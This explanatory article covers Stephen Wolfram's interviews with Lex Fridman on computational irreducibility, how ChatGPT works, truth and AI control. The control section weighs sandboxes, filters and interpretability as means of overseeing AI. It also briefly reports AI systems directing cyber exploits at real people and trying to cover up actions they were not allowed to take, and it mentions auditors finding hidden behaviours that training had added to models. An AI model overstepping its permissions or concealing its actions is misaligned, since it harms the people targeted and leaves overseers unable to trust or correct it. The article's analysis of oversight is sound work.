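# Lex Fridman's interviews with Stephen Wolfram on ChatGPT, computation and AI risk

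## What are these interviews, and what is computational irreducibility?

Stephen Wolfram is a physicist and computer scientist who founded Wolfram Research, which makes the mathematical software Mathematica, the programming language Wolfram Language and the question-answering site Wolfram|Alpha. Lex Fridman is a computer scientist who hosts a podcast of long interviews, many of them about AI. Wolfram has been a guest four times, in April 2020 (episode #89), September 2020 (#124), October 2021 (#234) and on 9 May 2023 (#376). In the 2023 episode he explained how ChatGPT works, talked about what a computer can treat as true, and gave his reasons for doubting that AI will wipe out humanity. Much of what he said relies on computational irreducibility, his term for the case where the only way to learn what a process will do is to run it step by step. He has argued for this idea since the early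 1980s.

There is no sign of a fifth interview. The Wolfram Physics Project's *Podcasts, Discussions & Interviews*, a list of his appearances up to August 2025, has no later Fridman episode. (It also leaves out #124 and #376, so this is weak evidence.)

### The four episodes

Fridman recorded the first conversation, *Stephen Wolfram: Cellular Automata, Computation, and Physics*, in November 2019 and released it on 18 April 2020. He opened by asking whether humans could find a common language with visiting aliens. Wolfram answered that AI is already a test case, "our first sort of example of alien intelligence", and that communicating with a neural network is hard but not absolutely impossible. He sees no clear line between intelligence and mere computation. He thinks the weather performs computations as sophisticated as a brain's, and that their shared history sets human minds apart.

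In the same episode, Wolfram gave an early version of his thinking about AI goals. Suppose someone tells an AI to maximise humanity's chances of survival. The best course depends on how long humanity is meant to survive. An owner can keep a company healthy for five years by cutting all its research, but the company burns out afterwards. An AI told to keep people safe for a thousand years might find similar measures. For the indefinite future, Wolfram said, the AI would have to report that the best course is "kind of undecidable", because one would have to run all the scenarios to see how they come out.

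AI is a minor topic in the second episode, *Stephen Wolfram: Fundamental Theory of Physics, Life, and the Universe*, which is mostly about Wolfram's attempt to derive physics from simple rules. He described deep learning as a burst of progress that began around 2011 or 2012, when a new method made many advances easy, and guessed that a significant fraction of those advances had already been made. That guess now looks wrong, since ChatGPT came out two years later. The Lex Fridman Podcast's outline of the third conversation has no chapter named for AI. The closest chapters are eleven minutes on what intelligence is, eight on computational equivalence (explained below) and sixteen on automated proof.

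In March 2023, before episode #376, Wolfram's company connected its software to ChatGPT so that the chatbot could pass questions to Wolfram|Alpha. At the end of that month, Fridman published episode #368 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher best known for arguing that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone.

Even so, very little of the conversation is about the dangers of AI. On the official page of the episode, *Stephen Wolfram: ChatGPT and the Nature of Truth, Reality & Computation*, the chapter "Dangers of AI" runs from 2:06:20 to 2:14:39, a little over eight minutes, or about 3 per cent of a recording that lasts more than four and a quarter hours. The subject first comes up in the previous chapter, on human and animal cognition, so the true share is somewhat larger. The chapter on how ChatGPT works lasts an hour, and the three on thermodynamics, entropy and observers in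 physics last 53 minutes in total. Wolfram gave a handful of short answers about extinction, and they make sense only to someone who knows the theory behind them.

### Running a rule to see what it does

Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change colour in steps according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The simplest kind has a single row of black and white cells, and each step is drawn as a new row below the last. Each new cell's colour depends on three cells in the row above: the one directly overhead and the ones to its left and right. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns black or white to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules, which Wolfram numbered.

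Write 1 for black and 0 for white. Rule 30 is

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

where OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ. Start from one black cell. The next row is 111. For the middle cell of the row after that, the three cells above are 1, 1 and 1, so centre OR right is 1, and 1 XOR 1 is 0. For the cell at the right-hand end they are 1, 0 and 0, and 1 XOR 0 is 1. Rule 90 is simpler still: new cell = left XOR right. MathWorld, the online encyclopedia of mathematics that Wolfram Research hosts, lists the first rows of each.

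| Row | Rule 30 | Rule 90 |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 101 |
| 2 | 11001 | 10001 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1010101 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 100000001 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut, though the two rules look equally simple. Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* (2002) points out that its pattern is Pascal's triangle with odd numbers in black and even numbers in white. Row 3 of Pascal's triangle is 1, 3, 3, 1, all odd, and Rule 90 gives 1010101. Row 4 is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, where only the ends are odd, and Rule 90 gives 100000001. The cell at position *x* in row *t*, counting from the centre, is the binomial coefficient C(*t*, (*t* + *x*)/2) modulo 2 when *t* + *x* is even, and white otherwise.

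There is also no need to calculate the enormous coefficient, because C(*t*, *k*) is odd exactly when every binary digit that is 1 in *k* is also 1 in *t*. One million has twenty binary digits, so twenty comparisons are enough to determine the color of any cell in row one million. One can tell immediately, for instance, that the row starts with a black cell, followed by 127 white cells and then another black one.

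Nobody knows a shortcut like this for Rule 30. To find the middle cell of row *n*, one runs the rule, which takes about *n*² cell updates, or a trillion for row one million. A computer can do that, and people have run the rule for a billion steps. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, traces the difficulty to a single term. If the three cells are *p*, *q* and *r*, Rule 30 is *p* + *q* + *r* + *qr* modulo 2. Without the product *qr*, it becomes Rule 150, which has a complete algebraic theory and shortcuts much like Rule 90's.

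A process is computationally irreducible if predicting it takes almost as many steps of computation as the process itself. This differs from chaos, where prediction fails because nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Rule 30 starts from one black cell and the rule fits on one line, so a forecaster has perfect information. Wolfram stresses that even then, predicting the result can take almost as many steps as running the rule.

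### Pockets of reducibility

An irreducible process can still have features that a shortcut will predict. Wolfram calls these pockets of reducibility. For example, predicting where one molecule of air in a sealed box will be in a minute would require following it through billions of collisions. But one line of arithmetic gives the pressure on the walls from the number of molecules, the volume and the temperature.

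Rule 30 has pockets too. From row 2 onwards, the left-hand ends of the rows in the table alternate between 1100 and 1101. The rule guarantees that they always will, because each of the first four digits depends only on digits among the first four in the row above. So we can tell without running the rule that row one million, an even row, begins with 1100. This order does not reach the centre. Wolfram found that over the first 100,000 steps, the boundary between the regular left side and the disordered rest moved away from the centre by about a quarter of a cell per step.

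In the second interview, Fridman asked whether Rule 30 contained such pockets of reducibility. Wolfram said it did, but that how big they are and what they allow one to say remain open questions. He added that people live in pockets of reducibility. In his account, science has concentrated on what it can predict, such as the motion of planets, and engineers mostly build things that behave predictably. He thinks a question picked at random will most likely have no shortcut.

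Irreducibility applies to a particular question about a system, so a system with no shortcut to the answer for one question may still be easy to predict on another. This matters for controlling AI, because people need to predict only some things about a machine's behaviour.

### The principle of computational equivalence

Wolfram expects irreducibility to be common, beyond one odd rule, because of a broader claim called the principle of computational equivalence. Under this principle, almost all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple are equally powerful as computers.

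The starting point is universality. A system is universal if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given a suitable starting state. Laptops are universal, and so are some very simple systems. Among the 256 elementary rules, mathematicians have proved that Rule 110 and three close relatives are universal. In 2007 Wolfram offered a prize for determining whether a very small Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, was universal. Scientific American reported in *A New Kind of Science Author Pays Brainy Undergrad $25,000* that a 20-year-old engineering student at Birmingham had won by proving that it was.

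The principle goes well beyond these results. Universality means only that *some* starting state will make a system do sophisticated work, perhaps one that an engineer has to contrive with great care. Wolfram claims that typical simple starting states are enough, as long as the resulting behaviour does not look obviously simple. He concludes that a brain or computer trying to forecast such a system cannot jump ahead and has to do comparable work, because both compute at the same top level of sophistication.

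That last step has a gap. Two universal computers can compute the same things, but one may be enormously faster than the other, and forecasting a system means computing its result before the system does. Wolfram himself notes, about Rule 30, that universality doesn't determine how long a particular result takes to compute. So even if the principle is true, showing that a given system is irreducible requires a further argument.

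In the first interview, Wolfram called the principle "a science fact", and Fridman objected that it only appears to be one. Wolfram granted that he had been glib. He compared its standing to that of the second law of thermodynamics, which is partly a law of nature, partly a mathematical result and partly a definition. He also said that nobody knows for sure whether the principle holds for brains or for the physical world. In *A New Kind of Science*, he likewise wrote that he had become more and more certain of the principle, but that some part of it could still turn out to be wrong.

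### What has a proof and what does not

Wolfram presents irreducibility as a follow-on to Kurt Gödel's theorem on unprovable statements and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem. The halting problem is to find a method that determines, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. A modern version of the argument starts by supposing that a program H could do it. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. D runs forever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When D is given its own text, either answer from H is wrong, so H cannot exist.

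The halting theorem is proven, but it concerns all programs at once and an unlimited stretch of time. Many individual programs obviously stop, and you can always find out what a program does in its first million steps by running it. Irreducibility is a claim about how much work it takes to get a finite answer about one particular system, and the halting theorem does not establish that claim for Rule 30 or any other particular system.

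For Rule 30 it is a conjecture. On 1 October 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the column of cells running down the centre of the pattern:

1. Does it always remain non-periodic?
2. Do black and white occur equally often in the long run?
3. Does computing the *n*th cell take at least an amount of work proportional to *n*?

The third question is about irreducibility, and Wolfram strongly suspects that the answer is yes. His evidence is that nobody has found a shortcut. The first billion cells contain 500,025,038 black and 499,974,962 white, his statistical tests have found no significant departure from randomness, and his attempt to train a neural network to predict the column failed. This is respectable evidence, but it doesn't prove that no shortcut exists. A proof would have to rule out every possible program, which mathematicians can rarely do. Even if the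 answer is yes, there could still be a much faster method than running the rule directly, which takes about *n*² updates. A method that needed only *n* operations would be consistent with a yes, and for the millionth cell it would cut a trillion operations to a million.

Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, the site of a personal project on the first question, listed all three questions as open in October 2026. The mathematician Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic, which left open whether a single one could. Condrey (2026) proved in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* that no column, including the centre one, can settle permanently on one colour. Nobody has ruled out repeating patterns of period two or more.

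In Rule 90, a cell's colour can be read off binary digits. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states would need at least 8,191 of them to produce the whole centre column of Rule 30 in a similar way, by reading the digits of *n*, lowest first. This excludes only the smallest machines of one type, so the third prize question is still open, as it was in 2019.

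## What did Wolfram say ChatGPT does, and can it tell the truth?

Wolfram says ChatGPT continues a text the way human-written text would probably continue. Much of what people write is true, so the continuation is often true, but nothing in the procedure checks whether it is. Wolfram explained this in an essay, *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, on 14 February 2023, and discussed it again with Fridman that May.

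### One word at a time

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. The software splits the text so far into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Wolfram mostly says "words"). It replaces each token with a long list of numbers, and these lists pass through the network once, from the first layer to the last. The network combines information from different parts of the text and multiplies it by weights, which are numbers set during training. GPT-3, the model whose published figures Wolfram uses in the essay, has 175 billion weights.

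The last layer gives a score *s* for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the "temperature", which sets how random the choice will be. In the essay's example, a small older model continuing "The best thing about AI is its ability to" gives "learn" a probability of 4.5 per cent and "do" 2.9 per cent, so "learn" is about 1.6 times as likely. Halving the temperature makes it 2.4 times as likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks "learn". Always taking the top word tends to produce flat, repetitive text, so Wolfram used a temperature of 0.8 for essays. He says that number works in practice but has no theory behind it.

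The software adds the chosen token to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model, so a 500-token answer takes 500 passes.

Counting which words follow a given passage on the web would not give ChatGPT the probabilities it needs, because almost every long passage is new. A vocabulary of 40,000 words allows 64 trillion possible three-word sequences. The network has to estimate probabilities for text that nobody has written, and Wolfram finds it remarkable that its estimates resemble human choices. ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, also trained it on people's ratings of its answers, so its probabilities don't simply reflect the text on the web.

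### Wide and shallow

Wolfram calls this kind of computation "wide and shallow". It is wide because it draws on a huge amount of human text, and shallow because each token comes from a single pass through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. To get row 1,000 of Rule 30, the cellular automaton from the previous section, a computer works out a thousand rows, each from the one before. A network with about a hundred layers can't do that in one pass unless it has learned a shortcut.

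Unlike ChatGPT, Wolfram|Alpha translates a question into a formal expression in Wolfram Language, then runs algorithms on it for as many steps as the answer needs. Wolfram calls the language computational, meaning that it describes things in the world formally so that a computer can work out the consequences. Wolfram|Alpha can answer a question only if someone has already built the relevant algorithms and data, while ChatGPT will attempt almost anything.

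Wolfram thought a model could get around this limit, though very inefficiently, by writing out intermediate steps and using its own text as scratch paper, since its output goes back in as input. He is clearly right about the inefficiency for brute calculation. A model that wrote one token per cell, at a hundred tokens a second, would need more than three hundred years to reach row one million of Rule 30, while an ordinary computer can do it in minutes.

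### Does meaning have a grammar?

Ordinary grammar isn't enough to explain why next-word prediction produces sense, because a sentence can be grammatical and still mean nothing. The essay's example is "Inquisitive electrons eat blue theories for fish." Wolfram hypothesizes that there is also a semantic grammar, a set of rules that determines whether a sentence can mean something, and that ChatGPT has implicitly found it.

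He compares this to the discovery of logic. As he imagines it, Aristotle listened to many arguments and noticed that some patterns worked whatever the words were. If all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, then Socrates is mortal, and one can swap in other words without breaking the argument. Much later George Boole found an algebra beneath such patterns, with "and", "or" and "not" combined to any depth. Wolfram puts ChatGPT at Aristotle's stage. It has picked up patterns from examples, and nobody has yet written down the system behind them. (He dated Boole's logic to 1830 in the interview. Boole was a teenager then, and published *The Mathematical Analysis of Logic* in 1847.)

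Wolfram's main evidence is that ChatGPT, a network of manageable size, can write sensible text about nearly anything. He argues that language must therefore be more regular than people had assumed. ChatGPT's success is evidence of regularities that a network can learn, but it is much weaker evidence that the rules are few or simple enough to write down. In the essay he notes that the network has roughly as many weights as there were words in its training text, so the network itself is not a compact set of rules.

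Later work has not settled the matter, and there seems to be no independent test of the hypothesis. Linguists have written formal rules of meaning for parts of English since around 1970, but never for the whole language. One finding fits a rival explanation, that models depend heavily on memory. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave AI agents research problems in physics and found that most did about as well without web access as with it. They concluded that the models had memorised large parts of the literature. A model could memorise the literature and also learn general rules, so the result doesn't refute Wolfram. Wolfram also treats the question as open, writing in *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?* (2026) that language models contain a representation of ideas "in a way that we don't yet scientifically understand".

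Even a complete semantic grammar would not distinguish true sentences from false ones. The essay's example is a sentence about an elephant that travelled to the Moon. The sentence makes sense and would be fine in a story, but the trip never happened.

### What counts as true

The episode has a 21-minute chapter called "Nature of truth". Wolfram has needed a working definition of truth for Wolfram|Alpha because it has to return an answer. He counts a statement as true if it follows correctly from stated rules, or if it belongs to a body of facts that people have collected and checked. Who won the Oscar for best actress is one of those collected facts, but the definition doesn't cover who the best actress is, because there is no agreed rule for working that out. It also doesn't cover whether someone is a good person, which Wolfram doesn't expect computation to settle.

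This is a sensible definition for a reference tool, but it covers less than the word "truth" suggests. A consequence is only as reliable as the rules it starts from, and a program can apply a gas law without error to a gas that doesn't obey it. Checked facts depend on the people who checked them. Wolfram's wrong date for Boole shows why he needs both parts of the definition, since someone has to look up the right date rather than calculate it.

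ChatGPT in 2023 had neither safeguard built in, and Wolfram described three results. It worked through a mathematical word problem convincingly but got the last two lines wrong. Asked for the tune from the film *2001*, it produced notes that turned out to be "Mary Had a Little Lamb". It also wrote a plausible essay on blue wolves, a species that doesn't exist.

All three errors fit Wolfram's account of how ChatGPT works. The first lines of a worked solution are similar from one problem to the next, but the last lines depend on the particular numbers. The notes of the nursery tune are probably written out on the web far more often than those of the film's music. An essay on an imaginary wolf can follow the same pattern as thousands of articles on real animals. In each case the form was right, so anyone who didn't already know the answer could easily miss the error.

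### Deep computation since 2023

Wolfram said in 2023 that language models don't do deep computation. That is still true of a single pass through the network, but it was wrong as a forecast of what the models would be able to achieve.

The change came largely from the route he had called inefficient. Developers trained models to write long chains of intermediate reasoning before answering. In *first proof submissions*, OpenAI recalls that a general-purpose reasoning model scored 35 out of 42 on the problems of the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The model had no tools or internet access. In October 2026, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* that the leading models had become able to do mathematical research that year. In November, as Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, the Anthropic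 mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers.

For the physics test, Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists. Without AI, a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, got 49 right, for an average of about $2.33 each. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the experts then found mistakes in their own solutions.

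One problem asked for the Page time, a quantity describing a black hole, in a particular four-dimensional setting. Models were expected to find a paper on a similar case in five dimensions, adapt its equations, write a program to solve them numerically and interpret the output. GPT-6 Astra got the right answer, but two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas where they no longer applied, the same sort of plausible error that Wolfram described in 2023.

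None of this shows that a model can skip steps in a computationally irreducible process. Proofs and clever calculations are often shortcuts, and Wolfram never claimed that every question lacks one. He was wrong about how much difficult science a language model could do by finding such shortcuts and writing out its reasoning.

Wolfram was slow to change his mind on this. In a livestream on 31 October 2025, three months after the Olympiad result, he said there was little evidence that language models would get much smarter. He listed chain-of-thought reasoning among the merely incremental improvements. He also rejected the idea of another breakthrough that would let AI "immediately do all of math and science", and named irreducibility as the main obstacle. AI still can't do *all* of math and science, but the rest of his forecast held up poorly over the following year. In the September 2026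 essay, he accepts that AI is sometimes very useful in mathematics, above all for searching and connecting the literature. He now puts more weight on human imagination in choosing which questions to ask.

### Exact tools

Wolfram's 2023 view that language models should hand exact work to other software has held up. In the livestream he said that humans can't run code in their brains and neither can language models, but both can use something that does. He described a method his company calls computation-augmented generation, which computes something new from the user's question and gives the model the result, whereas ordinary retrieval gives it an existing passage that resembles the question. He also recommended having a model turn a vague request into a short piece of Wolfram Language, which a person can read and correct before relying on it.

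He thinks his own technology, which he sells, is the best tool for this "by a rather large margin", but much of the best-known work of 2026 used other software. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes Python programs to search for solutions to mathematical problems. The division of labour is still the one he proposed. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), another test of AI agents on physics research, GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting made 194 tool calls on average, with a median of 111. The agents in Chandra and colleagues' test could run their own programs even when they had no web access, so their scores don't measure how well a language model would do without a computer.

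Wolfram also said in the livestream that language models will never entirely stop hallucinating (stating falsehoods fluently), though outside tools can greatly reduce the problem. The physics results are consistent with this. GPT-6 Astra missed one of 50 problems with web access and four without it, and in two of those four it wrongly answered that the problem had no solution. Each agent went through the set only once, so the difference may be chance. These error rates are for calculations, and the rate for plain factual questions could be quite different.

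Mathematicians can now use Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013, to enforce the first half of Wolfram's definition of truth, correct consequences of stated rules. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that they rewrite a proof as code that Lean can check, so they no longer have to verify every step by hand. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45 per cent came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers that had no Lean code because of a sign error.

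Lean checks the statement in the code, which may differ from the statement in the paper, so a reader has to compare the two. According to a passage from the Xena post that the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, 290 OpenAI theorems have Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One of these papers offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4.

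## Can people control AI systems whose behaviour they cannot predict?

Wolfram doubts that anyone can have complete control over an AI that is powerful enough to be useful. In the 2023 episode he gave the example of letting ChatGPT write code and run it on his own computer. The model becomes much more useful this way, because it can do whatever a program on that computer can do. For the same reason, its user may want a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to limit what a program can affect. Wolfram argued that no sandbox will be perfect:

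1. An AI that can do interesting things is a universal computer.
2. Universal computers behave irreducibly.
3. So no general method can foresee everything such an AI may do.
4. So no sandbox is perfect.

### Where the argument holds

An AI that can write and run programs is certainly a universal computer, but many useful AIs are not. For example, a network that detects tumours in X-rays computes its answer in a single pass. Wolfram wrote in his March 2023 essay *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* that this kind of computation is too shallow to be irreducible. He suspected that ChatGPT might be formally universal even without a computer to run code on, because its output is fed back in as input, but thought that in practice it did almost only shallow computation.

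Universal computers don't always behave irreducibly. For example, anyone can predict the output of a laptop that prints the same word forever. For the next step of his argument, Wolfram needs only the weaker premise that a universal computer *can* run irreducible programs and that nobody knows in advance which programs an AI will write.

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, proves the claim about general methods. Rice showed that if some programs have a certain property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs compute, then no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever output the number 11. Given any program P, someone could write a new program that runs P with its output switched off and then outputs 11 if P stops. Running the checker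 on the new program would reveal whether P stops, which would solve the halting problem, and Turing proved that impossible.

Strictly, the theorem is about idealised computers with unlimited memory. One could in principle check every possible state of a real machine, but a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states.

Rice's theorem rules out a method that is right about *all* programs, but not a proof about one particular program or a checker that is allowed to answer "don't know". Many programming languages already come with such a checker, which rejects some harmless programs because it can't prove them harmless. In the essay, Wolfram goes further than Rice's theorem, saying that people won't be able to "prove a theorem" that an AI will never do anything crazy, for any realistic definition of "crazy". But engineers are free to choose a design because they can prove things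 about it, and Rice's theorem has no bearing on whether they will succeed.

The argument about sandboxes has the same weakness, because a sandbox is also a program and can be far simpler than the program running inside it.

### A filter that never emits 11

A filter could sit between a program that produces whole numbers and the outside world, and pass only numbers from 1 to 10. The number 11 would then never get out, because the filter would block it. This proof holds for any program behind the filter, however irreducible its computation.

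For instance, the program could read the centre column of Rule 30 four cells at a time, as binary numbers. The column starts 1101 1100 1100 0101 1001 0011, or 13, 12, 12, 5, 9 and 3. The filter blocks the first three numbers and passes 5, 9 and 3. Nobody knows a shortcut for finding the millionth number that passes, but the filter ensures that it won't be 11.

We can't use the proof to predict which number will come next or what it will cause. If a machine uses the numbers as doses of a drug in milligrams, and 8 milligrams is fatal, the filter will let a fatal dose through. Narrowing the range to 1 to 7 would prevent this, but someone has to know already which doses kill. The proof also depends on the filter working as written and the program having no other effect on the world.

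Wolfram would probably reply that tighter limits make an AI less useful. In the essay he says that the only systematic way to avoid surprises is to make a system reducible, "which means it can't make use of the full power of computation". This is too strong, because the program behind the filter keeps all of its computing power and loses only ways of affecting the world. That loss can still be severe. A number from 1 to 10 carries about 3.3 bits, which may be enough to set a thermostat but is far too little to write software.

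Lean, the proof assistant from the previous section, is in effect a filter. A model can search for a proof by any method, and Lean accepts the result only if every step follows. Mathematicians lose very little by throwing away the rest. This works because they can state exactly what they want. Nobody can do the same for an AI that answers a company's email, since there is no precise definition of a harmless email. Wolfram also says in the essay that before telling an AI not to do "anything bad", people have to decide what that means, which he thinks is very hard. This difficulty looks like a bigger obstacle to control than irreducibility.

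Certainty may be the wrong standard for controlling AI. Wolfram points out that nobody can prove a country's leaders won't do anything crazy, and leaders have done crazy things quite often.

### Riding a horse

Since people can't predict everything an AI will do, Wolfram wants a new natural science of AI that looks for pockets of reducibility, the predictable features of irreducible processes. He compared this to riding a horse, where the rider doesn't understand what goes on inside the animal but can still get it to go where they want. In the essay he also compares AI to the weather. He expects the new science to be closer to psychology than to exact science, and to leave room for surprises such as "some strange AI analog of a hurricane or an ice age".

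Fridman's objection that a horse is not connected to the internet is a good one. A horse that bolts can hurt its rider and a few bystanders, and other riders can learn from the accident. Software connected to the internet can act in many places at once, perhaps before anyone notices a problem. People have also had thousands of years to breed horses they can ride. Wolfram concedes a similar point in the essay, writing that humans have been "co-evolving" with nature for billions of years but AIs are new. He concludes that arranging our way of life around AIs may matter more than the new science.

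### How far the science has come

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, is the field closest to what Wolfram asked for. Much of it concerns neurons, units that each take in numbers from earlier in the network and produce a new number. For years, most researchers thought single neurons were nearly impossible to interpret, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023 a project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

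In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was mostly mistaken. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures can be explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

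Anthropic published supporting evidence the next month. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two unrelated facts, the authorship of the fourth Gospel and the, name of a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, but adds the name "John" for both.

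However, a system can be unpredictable even when each of its parts is readable. Every cell of Rule 30 follows the same one-line rule, but there is no known shortcut for computing the centre column. A neural network also uses many neurons at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep active for each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

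In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its aim of fully understanding how networks work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may learn less by reading it. Much of the team's work involves monitoring a model as it runs or investigating what it did afterwards. This can be very valuable for control, but it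 does less to predict what the model will do.

### Who chooses the aims?

Wolfram told Fridman that AI has no objectives of its own, and that people have to choose among the enormous number of possibilities computation opens up. He has long held this view. In a piece on the website Edge, he said that goals are "what humans contribute", and that machines can increasingly take over carrying them out.

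Wolfram is right that no goal follows from computation alone, but a trained system can behave as though it had aims that nobody chose for it. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions that they weren't allowed to take. Whether or not these systems have objectives in Wolfram's sense, the people responsible for them didn't ask for this behaviour.

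Fridman also replied that future models may be good at answering the question of what to aim for, perhaps good enough that people simply take their advice. His other reply was that AI systems will shape people's choices. Wolfram agreed with this second point, saying that automatic suggestions are how AI could take over. In the essay he had imagined people receiving recommendations about everything they see, and brain implants that could make them "puppets of the AI". Fridman's scenario was more political, with an AI influencing members of Congress.

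There is now good evidence that AI can change minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy. Each person then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the position again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

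| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|:---|:---:|:---:|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. The debaters wrote 54 words per message in about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell when a persuader was making things up.

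In another experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, while people who had talked to canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behaviour.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, most of the effect on opinions had worn off. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

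In Fridman's scenario, a short-lived effect might be enough, since a member of Congress only has to stay persuaded until the vote. But members also hear from their staff, their party and lobbyists on the other side, while participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments heard from one persuader. The AI's lead was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. The 13-point shift among survey volunteers may therefore not carry over to legislators.

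However, automatic suggestions can influence people's decisions without changing their opinions. A member who lets an AI summarise bills and draft replies may accept what it writes because checking takes time. The AI would then be making some of the member's decisions. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test this kind of influence, which is closer to what Wolfram had in mind.

### Writing the rules down

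The interview barely covers how people would give their chosen aims to an AI. Wolfram's essay, which he has since turned into an ebook (Wolfram, 2026), has chapters on this. People can show an AI examples of what they want, but it will extrapolate from them in ways nobody can predict. They can also write instructions in a computational language, which people can read and check, though they can't work out all the consequences.

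Wolfram proposes an "AI constitution" for AIs that run large parts of society, written as far as possible in computational language. He doesn't think there is a correct one. An AI might have to choose between a policy that is very good for 99 per cent of people and very bad for the rest, and one that is fairly good for 60 per cent and fairly bad for 40. He regards this as an old problem of political philosophy that AI doesn't solve. Different countries might adopt different constitutions, and he thinks people could eventually have AIs with their own principles, except where everyone has to decide together.

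Wolfram then warns that even a carefully drafted constitution will have consequences that people don't like. People can patch human laws when that happens, but he says there is "no room for that" if AIs run everything autonomously. This is a reason to keep people able to amend the rules, which irreducibility doesn't prevent. If anything, his theory strengthens the case for amendment, because it implies that no first draft will be good enough.

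He has been more sceptical about particular laws. In a livestream, a viewer asked whether the law should require a watermark on AI-generated pictures and videos. Wolfram called this "a slippery and hopeless slope", because it's unclear what counts as AI-generated (*Future of Science Technology QA January 2 2026 Transcript*, 2026). He gave the example of software that removes red eyes from photographs, which people have used for years. The boundary is vague, but that doesn't make a rule hopeless, since a law could exempt small corrections like this one and still require a label on an entirely synthetic video.

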